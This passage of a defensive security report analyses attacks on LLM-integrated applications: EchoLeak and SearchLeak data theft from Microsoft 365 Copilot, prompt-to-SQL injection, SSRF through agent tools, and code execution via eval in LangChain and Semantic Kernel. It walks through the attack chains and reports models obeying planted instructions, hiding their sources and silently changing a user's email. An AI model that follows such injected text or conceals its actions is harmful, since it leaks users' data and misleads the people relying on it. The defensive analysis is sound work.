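**The CSP allowlist.** A Content Security Policy (CSP) tells the browser which servers a page may load content from. Microsoft's policy for images stopped the browser from contacting the researchers' server directly. The allowlist that Ravia printed has 29 distinct entries, most of them for Microsoft services, and 11 of these are wildcards that cover every subdomain. The policy depended on the allowed servers answering requests themselves rather than forwarding them.

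Ravia first found a SharePoint function that would fetch content from any address it received, but it worked only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Teams, which the CSP allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server at an address that contained the stolen data. The CSP governs only the browser's requests, so it could not block the request from Teams.

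Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, and seeing the email listed might have alerted the victim. But the email contained an instruction to its reader not to mention it, with compliance given as the reason, and Copilot did not list it.

Aim Labs, the research team that discovered the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the public advisory followed on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from external content before the model reads it. They also cite reports of new options that stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations.

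Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. But the attack was a demonstration by researchers, and Copilot had been vulnerable to a similar attack before. Rehberger describes a Copilot vulnerability from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed that vulnerability in July 2024, and EchoLeak later achieved the theft without a click. Ravia's claim is narrower and covers only zero-click attacks on a major AI application that do not need the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document.

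According to Ravia, the central fault is that an email from outside the company could direct the model to data inside it, which happens before any of the output controls apply. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". Tracking where information came from addresses this fault more directly than filtering links does. The output controls still matter because they can stop a model that has followed the wrong instructions from sending anything out.

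### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) concerns Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches an employee's mailbox, calendar and files. A link to the search page can contain search terms, as with ordinary search engines, and Copilot treated those terms as instructions.

An attacker could therefore write a prompt, put it in a link and send the link to an employee. One click ran the prompt in the employee's session with the employee's access, so an attacker who could only type prompts could act outside their own session. The attack closely resembles reflected XSS, in which a victim follows a link containing the attacker's script. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that look for suspicious websites were unlikely to flag it.

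In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Services often put one-time login codes in subject lines, and an attacker who has such a code may be able to get into another account.

Microsoft guarded against dangerous HTML in Copilot's replies by wrapping the output in a code block, so the browser would show any markup as text. But this happened only after Copilot had finished the reply. While Copilot was still writing, the page briefly rendered the raw HTML, and the browser requested the image. Varonis calls this a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

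The CSP failed much as it had in EchoLeak. The policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address that a user supplies. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker. Bing was already on the allowlist that Ravia published in 2025, and it was still there when Varonis ran its test, even though EchoLeak had shown that an allowed Microsoft service could forward data to an outsider.

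Each of the three flaws was necessary for the theft. If Copilot had treated the search terms only as search terms, the attacker could not have put HTML into the reply. If the page had escaped the reply as it arrived, the browser would not have requested the image. Without the route through Bing, the CSP would have blocked the request. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability chain under CVE-2026-42824, which it assigned on June 4, according to The Next Web.

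Microsoft rated the flaw "critical", although its published table for prompt injection rates attacks that need a click one step lower, as "important". The numerical scores were also lower than a "critical" rating suggests. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

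Varonis recommends that developers sanitise a reply, including every partial version, when the page displays it, and check their allowlists for any server that fetches addresses supplied by users. Checking the allowlists is harder than it sounds, because a wildcard entry covers servers that the developer may never have heard of, and the owner of an allowed domain can add a fetching feature at any time.

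### Choosing a defence

None of the usual defences covers both scripts and leaks without some cost to the user or the developer.

| Defence | What it stops | What can still happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the reply as plain text | Scripts, images and clickable links | Another program may find an address in the text and fetch it for a preview | Loss of all formatting |
| Escaping raw HTML during conversion | Scripts that the model writes as HTML | Markdown can still produce images and links | Loss of working HTML in replies |
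| Sanitising the finished HTML | Scripts and anything else the rules exclude | Images and links leak data if the rules permit them | Regular updates and careful rules |
| A strict CSP | Scripts and images from servers outside the allowlist | Clicked links leak data, and allowed servers may forward requests | Upkeep of the allowlist, and broken content when it is too short |
| Not rendering external images or links | Leaks through images and clicks | Scripts still run if nothing else stops them | Loss of pictures and source links |

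Plain text is enough more often than developers seem to assume. A moderator reading a model's assessment of a post needs only a few sentences, as does a shop employee reviewing a complaint. Escaping is nearly as simple and, unlike any filter, does not have to recognise an attack, because it treats all markup alike. Its main weakness is that Markdown images use no HTML. If a developer escapes the HTML in a model's output and then lets the converter create images, scripts will not run, but the images can still leak data.

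Sanitising suits applications whose users need tables, headings and other rich formatting. A sanitiser has to interpret HTML exactly as the browser does, and people keep finding cases where the two differ. OSV's *GHSA-29pj-957v-52mc* (2026) describes one from August 2026 in league/commonmark, a Markdown converter with a filter for unsafe links. Browsers ignored certain characters that the filter did not, so a dangerous link could pass the filter and still work in the browser. EchoLeak's link filter failed because of a similar mismatch between two programs.

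Settings can also cover less than their names suggest. TanStack's library lets developers supply a function that checks link and image addresses, but the function does not examine raw HTML. A developer who uses it to block external images but also allows raw HTML blocks only the images written in Markdown.

A CSP works best as a second layer behind escaping or sanitising. OWASP recommends a strict one against XSS, and a CSP hindered both Copilot attacks, since the researchers had to find a way around it each time. For images, the safest allowlist names only servers that deliver fixed files. An image policy does not control where links lead, so it does not protect someone who clicks one. An app that displays replies without a browser has no CSP and needs its own check.

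Removing external links and images is the most direct way to stop the leaks. Rehberger reports that Amazon fixed a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer rendering links. The shop's assistant could manage with links to the shop's own pages, but a research assistant's answers would be harder to check without links to its sources. Rehberger's general advice is to block only links and images that point to untrusted domains. The shop would then need a list of trusted domains, and servers that forward requests would still be a problem.

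Some applications have to run HTML from a model because users ask them to build web pages and small games. They usually show the result in a sandboxed frame, whose settings determine what the page can do. FastGPT, a platform for building AI applications, blocks scripts in its frames, which is safe but rules out most games. Hugging Face's chat interface allowed scripts and forms but little else. According to SemanticDiff's *Grant artifact preview iframes safe capabilities (pointer lock, sensors, fullscreen)*, generated apps that needed mouse capture, motion sensors or full-screen display broke without an error message, so the developers loosened the settings in 2026.

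A frame that permits scripts can be a weak barrier if the developer misconfigures it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50733* describes a chat application that previewed unsanitised HTML in such a frame, where a script might steal API keys from the browser's storage. A browser normally prevents this by treating a sandboxed frame as a separate website, but a developer can turn that separation off. assistant-ui's *Sandboxes for HTML* describes a stricter arrangement that gives every preview its own web address, so the code inside cannot reach the application's cookies or storage. Even then, a model that has followed hostile instructions may already have written private data into the page. The frame can send that data out by loading an image, unless a CSP applies inside the frame as well.

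## Database queries, templates and network requests written by a model

Many assistants act on model output before any reply reaches the browser. To answer a question about an order, the online shop's assistant has to look up the order, and some applications let the model write the database query for this. The query runs on the company's servers before the reply is displayed, so displaying the reply safely can't stop a harmful query.

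### From a question to a query

Most business databases take commands in SQL, a language for reading and changing tables of records. Frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex let a developer connect a model to such a database in a few lines of code. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in three steps. The framework puts the user's question and a list of the database's tables and columns into a prompt, and the model writes a query. The framework then extracts the query from the model's output and runs it. Finally, it adds the results to the prompt, and the model writes an answer in ordinary language.

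The query runs with the assistant's permissions. If the person asking has fewer permissions, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, meaning that the person can use it to do things they aren't allowed to do directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* about assistants that use one shared account with broader rights than the person asking.

LangChain offers two versions of this arrangement. The simpler version, a chain, runs one query per question. The other, an agent, can run several and read the results of each before writing the next.

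### Prompt-to-SQL injection

In ordinary SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or a number, and the application pastes them into a query. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues studied attacks in which the attacker's words lead a model to write the harmful query in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025). They built a small job site with LangChain and gave the chatbot's database account full permissions on the tables of users and job adverts. They later reproduced the attacks with LlamaIndex.

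With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot deleted a table, changed records and listed every user's details when the researchers asked directly. Each attack worked in all 20 attempts. The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One rule prohibited queries that change data. It withstood a crude attempt to override it, but a more elaborate attempt succeeded every time. Another rule limited users to their own records, but it failed when a user falsely claimed to be someone else.

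In the indirect attacks, an attacker planted text in a job advert. When another user asked about vacancies, the chatbot read the advert among the query results and replied that there were no jobs. This worked every time against the chain and 60% of the time against the agent. A more serious attack needed several queries, so it worked only against the agent. The planted text made the agent change another user's email address and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. An attacker who controls the email address on an account can often take over the account by resetting its password.

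Pedro and colleagues tried the attacks on seven models. Two, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run as agents. The other five (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna) were vulnerable to every attack, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 either revealed the email change in their answers or got stuck repeating it. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. These models are now old, and similar techniques failed when Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried them on newer models in 2026.

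The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack local copies of five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. Each case was one attack on one application paired with one model. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 cases where the attack could apply, and a model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11.

Some attacks could not work because of how the developers had built the application. Dataherald's code blocked any query that would change data, and Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so the email attack was impossible in both, whatever the model wrote.

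Public reports of attackers destroying a company's database this way remain rare. Pedro and colleagues suggest this is because companies disclose little and such systems are new. That is plausible, but reports would also be rare if few attackers had tried.

### Four defences and their measured effect

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into an extension for LangChain called LangShield:

- Query checking lets through only queries that read data. It stopped every attack that changed the database and took 0.7 milliseconds on average.
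- Query rewriting replaces each sensitive table in a query with a version that contains only the current user's rows. It stopped both attacks that read other people's data, and took 1.87 milliseconds.
- Preloading puts the user's own data into the prompt in advance, so the model has less need to query the database. It stopped the same two attacks, but it suits only small amounts of data.
- A second model, the LLM guard, inspects query results for hidden instructions before the first model reads them.

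Only the guard stopped the false answer about vacancies. The query in that attack was a legitimate request for public job adverts, so it contained nothing to block or rewrite.

The GPT-3.5 guard caught 55% of 60 malicious texts when it received only the query results, and all 60 when it also received the user's question and had to write a thought about the results first. A faster version took about 0.43 seconds per check and caught 99.55% of a larger set of 1,120 texts, missing about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, though GPT-4 had generated these for the test.

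The malicious texts came from attacks on applications without the guard, and from variations that a model wrote. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who keeps adjusting a text to get it past the guard. Query checking and rewriting are less exposed to this problem because ordinary code does them and no wording in the prompt can change its rules, though the code can still miss some harmful queries.

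### Why parameterised queries are not enough

The standard cure for SQL injection is the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The developer writes the query in advance and leaves a placeholder for each value:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`

If the application sends the order number to the database separately from the command, a customer who types a command in place of the number only makes the database look for an order with that text as its number.

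Prepared statements protect the values in a query whose structure the developer has fixed. When a model writes the whole query, the structure is also untrusted, and the database can prepare a command to delete a table as easily as a command to read one. According to Pedro and colleagues, tools that sanitise SQL cannot flag these attacks either, because the model can write a complete query with no placeholders to inspect.

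Neuron, a PHP framework for building agents, had a tool that prepared and executed whatever SQL it received, according to *CVE-2025-67510 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database. An attacker who influenced the model could therefore delete data or change permissions, as far as the database account allowed.

Neuron also had a tool that was supposed to be read-only. It checked the first word of each query and compared the rest with a blocklist. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67509 Detail*, the blocklist omitted a type of read query that saves its results as a file on the database server. The attack still needed an account with permission to write files and a server configured to allow it, so a more restricted account would have stopped it. Neuron fixed both tools in version 2.8.12.

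Parameterised queries handle values safely but cannot make a model-written query safe, so OWASP's general advice to use them for all database operations that involve model output can mislead. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, adds read-only execution and checks on the generated query to that advice. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say more explicitly that prepared statements are still necessary but not sufficient once the model generates the query's structure.

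### Limiting the shop assistant's queries

Suppose customer 5120 gets the shop's assistant to write two queries. One lists the names and addresses of all 200,000 customers, and the other deletes all orders. Both succeed if the assistant's database account has full permissions.

A read-only account stops a model's queries from deleting data but not from exposing it. An early version of *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) tested this defence on a bookshop application with about two million reviews. The restricted account blocked every attack that changed data but neither of the two that read other users' records. The defence is still useful, but the researchers left it out of LangShield because developers have to set it up in the database itself.

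The shop needs row-level permissions to protect the list. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, let a developer attach a rule to a table that limits which rows a user can read. When customer 5120 logs in, the shop's server sends the database the customer number for that session. The query for every customer's address then returns only that customer's row. The shop must prevent model-written queries from changing the customer number. It should also run those queries from an account that doesn't own the table, because PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from these rules.

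A database should enforce permissions even when the model has been told what they are. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested models on 21,502 combinations of a question and a user role, across 53 databases. Models that had been given the rules still wrote queries that broke them, and some did so after reasoning correctly about the rules. Fei and Yang want the database to keep enforcing permissions. They study the model's compliance mainly because a blocked query leaves the user without an answer, even when a permitted query could have provided one.

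Customers of a shop probably ask only a few types of question, so the shop may not need model-written SQL. A developer can write a fixed query for each type, such as one that finds a customer's orders between two dates. The model chooses the query and supplies the dates. The shop's code checks that they are dates and takes the customer number from the login. Parameterised queries work fully here because the model supplies only values. Pedro and colleagues put this approach first in their advice to developers. However, the assistant cannot answer questions nobody planned for, which matters more for a tool that helps employees explore sales data.

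A fixed query can still leak data if the model supplies the wrong value. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that took an order number from the conversation and looked the order up without checking who owned it. The order numbers followed a predictable six-digit pattern, so a user could ask about other people's orders and receive their email and delivery addresses. The lookup should have returned only orders belonging to the logged-in customer.

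Limiting how many rows a query can return and how long it can run reduces the damage when database permissions are too broad. LangChain's standard prompt includes an instruction to limit the number of results, but a jailbroken model may ignore it, and it makes an exception for users who ask for more. If a shop's code enforces a limit of 50 rows per query, copying 200,000 addresses takes at least 4,000 queries instead of one, which gives the shop time to notice.

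A row limit does not restrict how much work a query causes. A query that compares each of a million orders with every other order involves about a trillion pairs, even if it returns a single number. Wang and colleagues point out that such a query can be valid SQL and break no access rule, and that the model has little information for estimating how much work it will take. The database therefore needs to cancel queries that exceed a time limit.

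Permissions also apply to each query separately, so a user can combine the results of several permitted queries to learn something they aren't allowed to see. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can work them out from hourly wages and hours worked. The risk is minor when the user is a customer who can read only their own records, but serious when the user is an employee with access to many people's data.

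### Model output used as a template

A template is a text with gaps that a program fills in, such as an email that begins "Dear" and continues with the customer's name. Template engines can also evaluate expressions, for example to add up the prices in an order. When a model's reply fills a gap in a template written by the developer, the engine inserts the reply as text. But if the application gives the engine the reply as the template itself, the engine evaluates any expressions the reply contains, which is called server-side template injection.

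Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case from *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in which an application passed a model's response directly to Jinja2, a template engine for Python. An attacker who got the model to write template expressions could run operating-system commands on the server. The severity of such a flaw depends on the engine, the parts of the program a template can reach and any sandbox. Liu and colleagues received 23 CVE identifiers for the flaws they found in agents, not all of which were template flaws.

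The repair resembles a parameterised query, since the developer writes the template in advance and passes in the model's text as a value. If the shop's marketing staff want the model to draft whole email templates, the shop can use a simpler program that replaces a short list of placeholders without evaluating any code in the template.

### Requests sent from inside the network

Some assistants fetch information from web addresses to answer questions. If the model chooses the address, an attacker may be able to make the server send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach, such as an administrative page open only to the company's own machines. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the request comes from a machine inside the network.

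In 2023, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, confirmed such a flaw (CVE-2023-32786) in a LangChain component. The component let a model call web services using their documentation.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a vulnerable test application, TicketOracle, to study this problem and published the results in August 2026. Its assistant answers questions about concerts and has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete users. The assistant's tool can reach this service, although outsiders cannot contact it directly.

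The researchers tested five scenarios. In four of them, the attacker typed instructions into the chat:

- Port probing: the assistant revealed whether a service was running at a particular internal address.
- Data leak: the assistant fetched users' personal details and repeated them.
- State change: the assistant triggered an administrative action, such as deleting a user, and reported the result.
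- Blind request: the assistant triggered a similar action, but the server returned an empty response, so the researchers confirmed success from a log.

In the fifth scenario, the attacker hid instructions in a concert review, and the assistant read them while answering another user's question.

The researchers ran the tests in April 2026 on seven models, with ten trials per scenario. They also wrote a hardened prompt with a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others. This table shows the number of successful attacks out of ten.

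| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review, original prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
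| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four columns are for the original prompt. The hardened prompt blocked all four typed attacks on every model.

The models did not refuse more often when a request was more damaging. GPT-oss never leaked the user records but carried out the state change every time. Across all seven models, the state change succeeded in 50 of 70 trials and the data leak in 37.

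With the hardened prompt, the planted review became more effective against Llama and stopped working against GPT-oss. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening amplified the attack on Llama. However, they had also changed the review, adding a false claim that the list of permitted addresses now included the internal one. The rise from six to ten may have come from this new text rather than the hardened prompt. The result still shows that the list could not block the request once Llama accepted the claim, because the list existed only in the prompt and the tool would fetch any address.

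The table supports Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's conclusion that the choice of model affects how often an attack succeeds, since the application stayed the same and the results ranged from complete success to complete failure. They also conclude that the architecture creates the flaw. This conclusion rests on reasoning, because they did not test a version whose code restricted the tool. The reasoning is sound, because no model's reply could make the tool contact the administrative service if the tool were unable to do so.

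The exact success rates are less certain. The ten trials for each scenario took place in a single conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the requests continued. Even ten independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also did not refine their prompts to defeat the models that refused, so a success rate of zero does not show that a model would resist a more persistent attacker.

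A purpose-built application like TicketOracle also cannot show how common the flaw is. TicketOracle had an unrestricted tool and an unprotected administrative service, and the researchers assumed that the attacker could guess the service's internal addresses. A real company may have fixed any of these weaknesses, or may have a more dangerous internal service.

The most direct fix is to stop the model from choosing addresses. If the shop's assistant needs to track a parcel, the model can supply a tracking number, and the shop's code can check it and build the courier's web address. The code should also check any redirect, since a permitted site could forward the request to an internal address. Egress rules, which control the network traffic leaving a system, can block the assistant's server from contacting internal services it does not need. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also advise companies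 to require a login for administrative services, even when only machines inside the network can reach them.

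## Generated code that the application runs

A database query runs inside a database, which can reject it. Some applications also let a model write programs in a general-purpose language, usually Python, and run them on the company's own server. Such a program can use whatever the application can use, including files, passwords and connections to other machines.

### Why applications run a model's code

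A language model answers by predicting text, which is an unreliable way to multiply long numbers or add up ten thousand sales, whereas a short program can do both reliably. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a web application that accepts maths problems in ordinary language, has a model write code to solve them, and runs the code. Similarly, when someone uploads a spreadsheet to a data analysis application and asks which product sold best, the model writes a few lines of code to add up the sales of each product, and the application runs them. Applications also use generated code for filtering, with a short expression that selects the records matching a request.

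Python's built-in function `eval` takes a piece of text, treats it as a Python expression and returns the result, so `eval("12 * 7")` returns 84. An expression can also call a function that reads a file or starts another program, and `eval` will run it with the application's permissions. A related function, `exec`, runs whole programs. Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, has its own `eval` for calculations on columns.

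If the online shop's assistant calculates refunds by passing the model's text to `eval`, `eval` becomes a sink, and a customer's message can influence what code the shop's server runs.

### LLMMathChain

One of the first published flaws of this kind was in LLMMathChain, a LangChain component for answering maths questions. It asked a model to turn the question into Python and then ran the result, so a prompt injection could make it run any code the attacker wanted. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) dates the public record to April 5, 2023, and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

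Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.142)* (2023) attributes the flaw to the component's use of `exec` and `eval`, and recommends upgrading to version 0.0.142 or later. Snyk demonstrated the flaw by asking for the secret key the application uses to pay for OpenAI's models as part of a calculation, without trying to bypass the model's safety training. The component didn't need the key to solve maths problems, but could access it because it ran the model's code with all the application's permissions.

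### LLMSmith

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for the same pattern in 11 frameworks for building LLM applications. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at a function that runs code, such as `eval` or `exec`, and works backward through the chain of calls until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. One chain in LangChain led from a function that sets up an assistant that answers questions about a table to an `exec` call in LangChain's Python tool.

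LLMSmith analyses only the files that mention its target function, so it processed all 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, a general tool for mapping function calls, failed to finish four of them within an hour.

A call chain shows that one function can lead to another, but not that a user's input can reach the second one. The researchers checked the chains by hand and found that 44 of the 51 could run arbitrary code. In some of the others, an attacker could not control what reached the dangerous function, or the framework ran the code in an isolated container. The search found 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 have CVE identifiers. Three vulnerabilities did not involve a prompt, because the attacker supplied a file or sent a request directly to the application.

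The researchers then tested 51 deployed applications. They knew from public code that 24 used a vulnerable function, and chose the other 27 because their descriptions resembled those of vulnerable applications. A model can invent a plausible result for code it never ran, so the researchers first asked for calculations whose results a model could not guess, such as the hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a random string. They achieved remote code execution on 16 applications and SQL injection on one more. On 14 of the 16, they could take full control of the server.

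These numbers do not show how common the flaw was among LLM applications in general, because the researchers picked applications that were likely to have it. The numbers also understate the risk in applications that ran generated code, because 13 of the 51 were broken and 10 could not run code. The attack worked on 16 of the other 28. Two of the applications that resisted it ran the code in the user's own browser, where it could not harm the server.

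Seven of the 16 applications ran the researchers' commands without any trick. In another seven, the researchers had to get past the model's instructions or safety training, and in the last two they had to get past restrictions on the code. So an attacker needed a jailbreak, or something like one, in fewer than half of the successful cases. These applications were built to run code, and a model has little reason to refuse a request to do so.

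When an application runs generated code, a jailbreak can also affect people outside the user's own session. Liu, Deng and colleagues used the access they had gained to rewrite local copies of real applications. The altered versions gave other users false answers or copied the API keys they entered.

### Later searches

Liu, Zhang and colleagues criticise LLMSmith for raising many false alarms and missing indirect function calls, which are common in Python. Their tool, AgentFuzz, tests the running application instead. It uses a model to write prompts aimed at a particular function, measures how close each prompt comes to the sink, and rewrites the most promising ones until one triggers the flaw. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws, including code injection and SQL injection, in 14 of 20 open-source agents. Existing methods had missed 24 of these flaws.

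One of these flaws was in a tool that searched documents and checked the user's permissions. The tool passed part of the search text to `eval`. A developer reviewing the agent for risky features might well have overlooked this tool, because nothing about searching documents suggests that it runs code.

*Agent Audit* (2026) goes back to examining source code and treats the value returned by a model call as tainted. It also gives more weight to a warning if the code belongs to a tool that a model can call. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) found 41 flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model, and attributed 20 of them to generated code.

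### A hotel search that ran code

In May 2026 Microsoft described another search function that evaluated its input. The function was in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected the In-Memory Vector Store, which keeps records in the program's memory and finds those closest in meaning to a request.

Microsoft's researchers built a demonstration agent that looked for hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search function and supplies "Paris" as the city. The function discards the hotels in other cities and ranks the rest by similarity to the request. To discard the other cities, it builds a filter, which is a single line of Python:

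`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

The word `lambda` defines a small function without a name. Here `x` stands for one hotel, and the function returns "true" if that hotel's city is Paris. Semantic Kernel built this line as text, placing the model's value between the quotation marks without escaping it, and passed the line to `eval`. As in SQL injection, a value with the right punctuation could end the quoted text early, and Python would read the rest of the value as code.

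The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent's search function used this store with the default settings. Microsoft's researchers used a single prompt to open the calculator program on the computer running the agent. Security researchers often open the calculator as a harmless way to prove that they could have run anything. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists the severity as 9.9 out of 10.

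### Why the blocklist failed

Semantic Kernel's developers expected that a filter might contain hostile code, so the framework checked every filter before running it. The check first turned the text into an abstract syntax tree, which represents each operation, name and value in the code as a separate node. It then rejected any filter that was not a `lambda` or that contained a name from a list of dangerous functions and attributes (an attribute is a value or function attached to an object, as `city` is attached to `x`). The framework ran the remaining filters with Python's built-in functions removed, so that a filter could not simply open a file.

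Microsoft's researchers bypassed these defenses. The blocklist lacked several of the names they used. The `lambda` rule checked only the outer form of the code, but a `lambda` can contain hostile code. Removing the built-in functions closed only one of the routes to dangerous operations.

Microsoft calls blocklists in languages like Python "inherently fragile". Python lets a running program inspect almost anything in its own memory. Each value is connected to other objects, such as the definition of its type, and a program can follow these connections to a powerful function without using that function's ordinary name. A blocklist works only if its developer has thought of every such route. New versions of the language and newly installed libraries can add routes, so a complete list may later develop gaps.

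Liu, Deng and colleagues had already found weak restrictions of this kind. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables, limited the keywords and functions that generated code could use, but the researchers bypassed those limits. They also bypassed LlamaIndex's fix for a flaw in a similar component.

### The four-layer fix

Microsoft repaired Semantic Kernel mainly with allowlists, which reject everything that the developers have not approved. According to Microsoft, the new check has four layers:

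- The filter may contain only safe kinds of syntax, such as comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values and logical operations like "and" and "or".
- If the filter calls a function, that function must be on a list of safe ones.
- The filter may not use certain attributes that lead into Python's internal structure.
- The only name that may stand on its own is the filter's parameter, the `x` in the hotel example.

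The Paris filter passes because it only compares an attribute of `x` with a fixed value. A filter that contains any standalone name other than `x` fails at the fourth layer, even if nobody has recognised that name as dangerous.

Omissions from an allowlist are also easier to notice than omissions from a blocklist. If the developers leave something harmless off an allowlist, a legitimate filter stops working and a user complains. Leaving something dangerous off a blocklist causes no visible problem until someone exploits the gap.

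The third layer is still a blocklist. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* describes the patch as a set of forbidden attribute names, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a code change with a similar description. A filter has to read attributes such as `x.city`, whose names vary by application, so a framework cannot come with a fixed list of safe ones. It could build a list from the fields each developer declares for their records, which would be stricter than a blocklist. This blocklist should matter less than the old one did, because the other layers restrict what a filter can do with any attribute it reaches.

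Developers can get the fix by upgrading the Python package to version 1.39.4. As a workaround, GitLab also suggests not using the In-Memory Vector Store in production. Companies can't tell from upgrading whether anyone attacked the agent beforehand, so Microsoft advises them to search their records for signs of an attack, such as an agent unexpectedly starting other programs.

### The same pattern in Langroid

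Two similar flaws in Langroid, another Python framework, were disclosed in May 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) describes one in an agent that answered questions about documents. The agent had a model write an expression for a calculation, and Langroid passed the expression to the `eval` function in pandas. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) describes the same mistake in TableChatAgent, which answers questions about tables. Liu, Deng and colleagues had already listed TableChatAgent as vulnerable in the October 2024 version of their study.

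Langroid 0.53.15 sanitises the input to both components by default. According to the advisories, this tackles "the most common attack vectors", so less common ones may still work. Langroid also added warnings to its documentation, but these only help developers who read them before building a public application.

### Whether a better model would have prevented it

Microsoft concludes that the fault in the hotel agent lay in the framework, which trusted the value that the model supplied, and not in the model. The model turned a request into a function call, as its designers intended. Microsoft draws the same conclusion from CVE-2026-25592, a related flaw that let an attacker escape a sandbox, and tells developers that "your LLM is not a security boundary". They should treat any value that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

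A model could still have stopped the attack by refusing. The hotel search ran hostile code only because the model passed on a "city" that was plainly not a city name. In seven of the applications that LLMSmith broke into, the researchers first had to overcome the model's instructions or training, so a model that refused would have protected those applications. Two of the seven models that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested on TicketOracle refused every attack.

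*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* measured how well a model's own caution can prevent attacks. It tested GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts based on real flaws in MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. Without a defence, 56.61% of the attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 6.69% when each tool's description included a warning about the specific risk, and to 0.04% when the model also had to reconsider each call before making it.

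The study presents this as an alternative to repairing the code, noting that 4 of the 41 repairs it examined left the flaw exploitable. But both of its measures count successful attacks, so they do not show how many legitimate requests the more cautious model refused. Some of the effect may also have come from a general increase in caution, since a warning about the wrong vulnerability lowered the rate to 9.89%, not far above the 6.69% for the correct one.

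Even a 0.04% success rate is worrying when one success can give an attacker control of a server. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a thousand would have about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

Models also lack information they need to refuse reliably. A model is given a tool's name, description and accepted values, but not the code behind it. The model in the hotel agent had no information showing that Python would evaluate the city name. It might have treated a city that looked like code as suspicious, but a model that refused to pass on anything resembling code would be little use to programmers.

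Semantic Kernel's developers also don't choose the model. Companies that build agents with the framework connect whichever model they like, and Microsoft used a local one in its own demonstration. A better-trained model would have made the attack less likely in some of these agents, whereas the fix to the framework protects every agent updated with it. Microsoft's conclusion therefore holds for framework maintainers. A company running an agent on an unpatched framework has more reason to care how readily its model refuses.

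### Replacing general code with something smaller

LLMMathChain and the hotel filter both used a complete programming language for a task that needed very little of it. A developer can often avoid `eval`.

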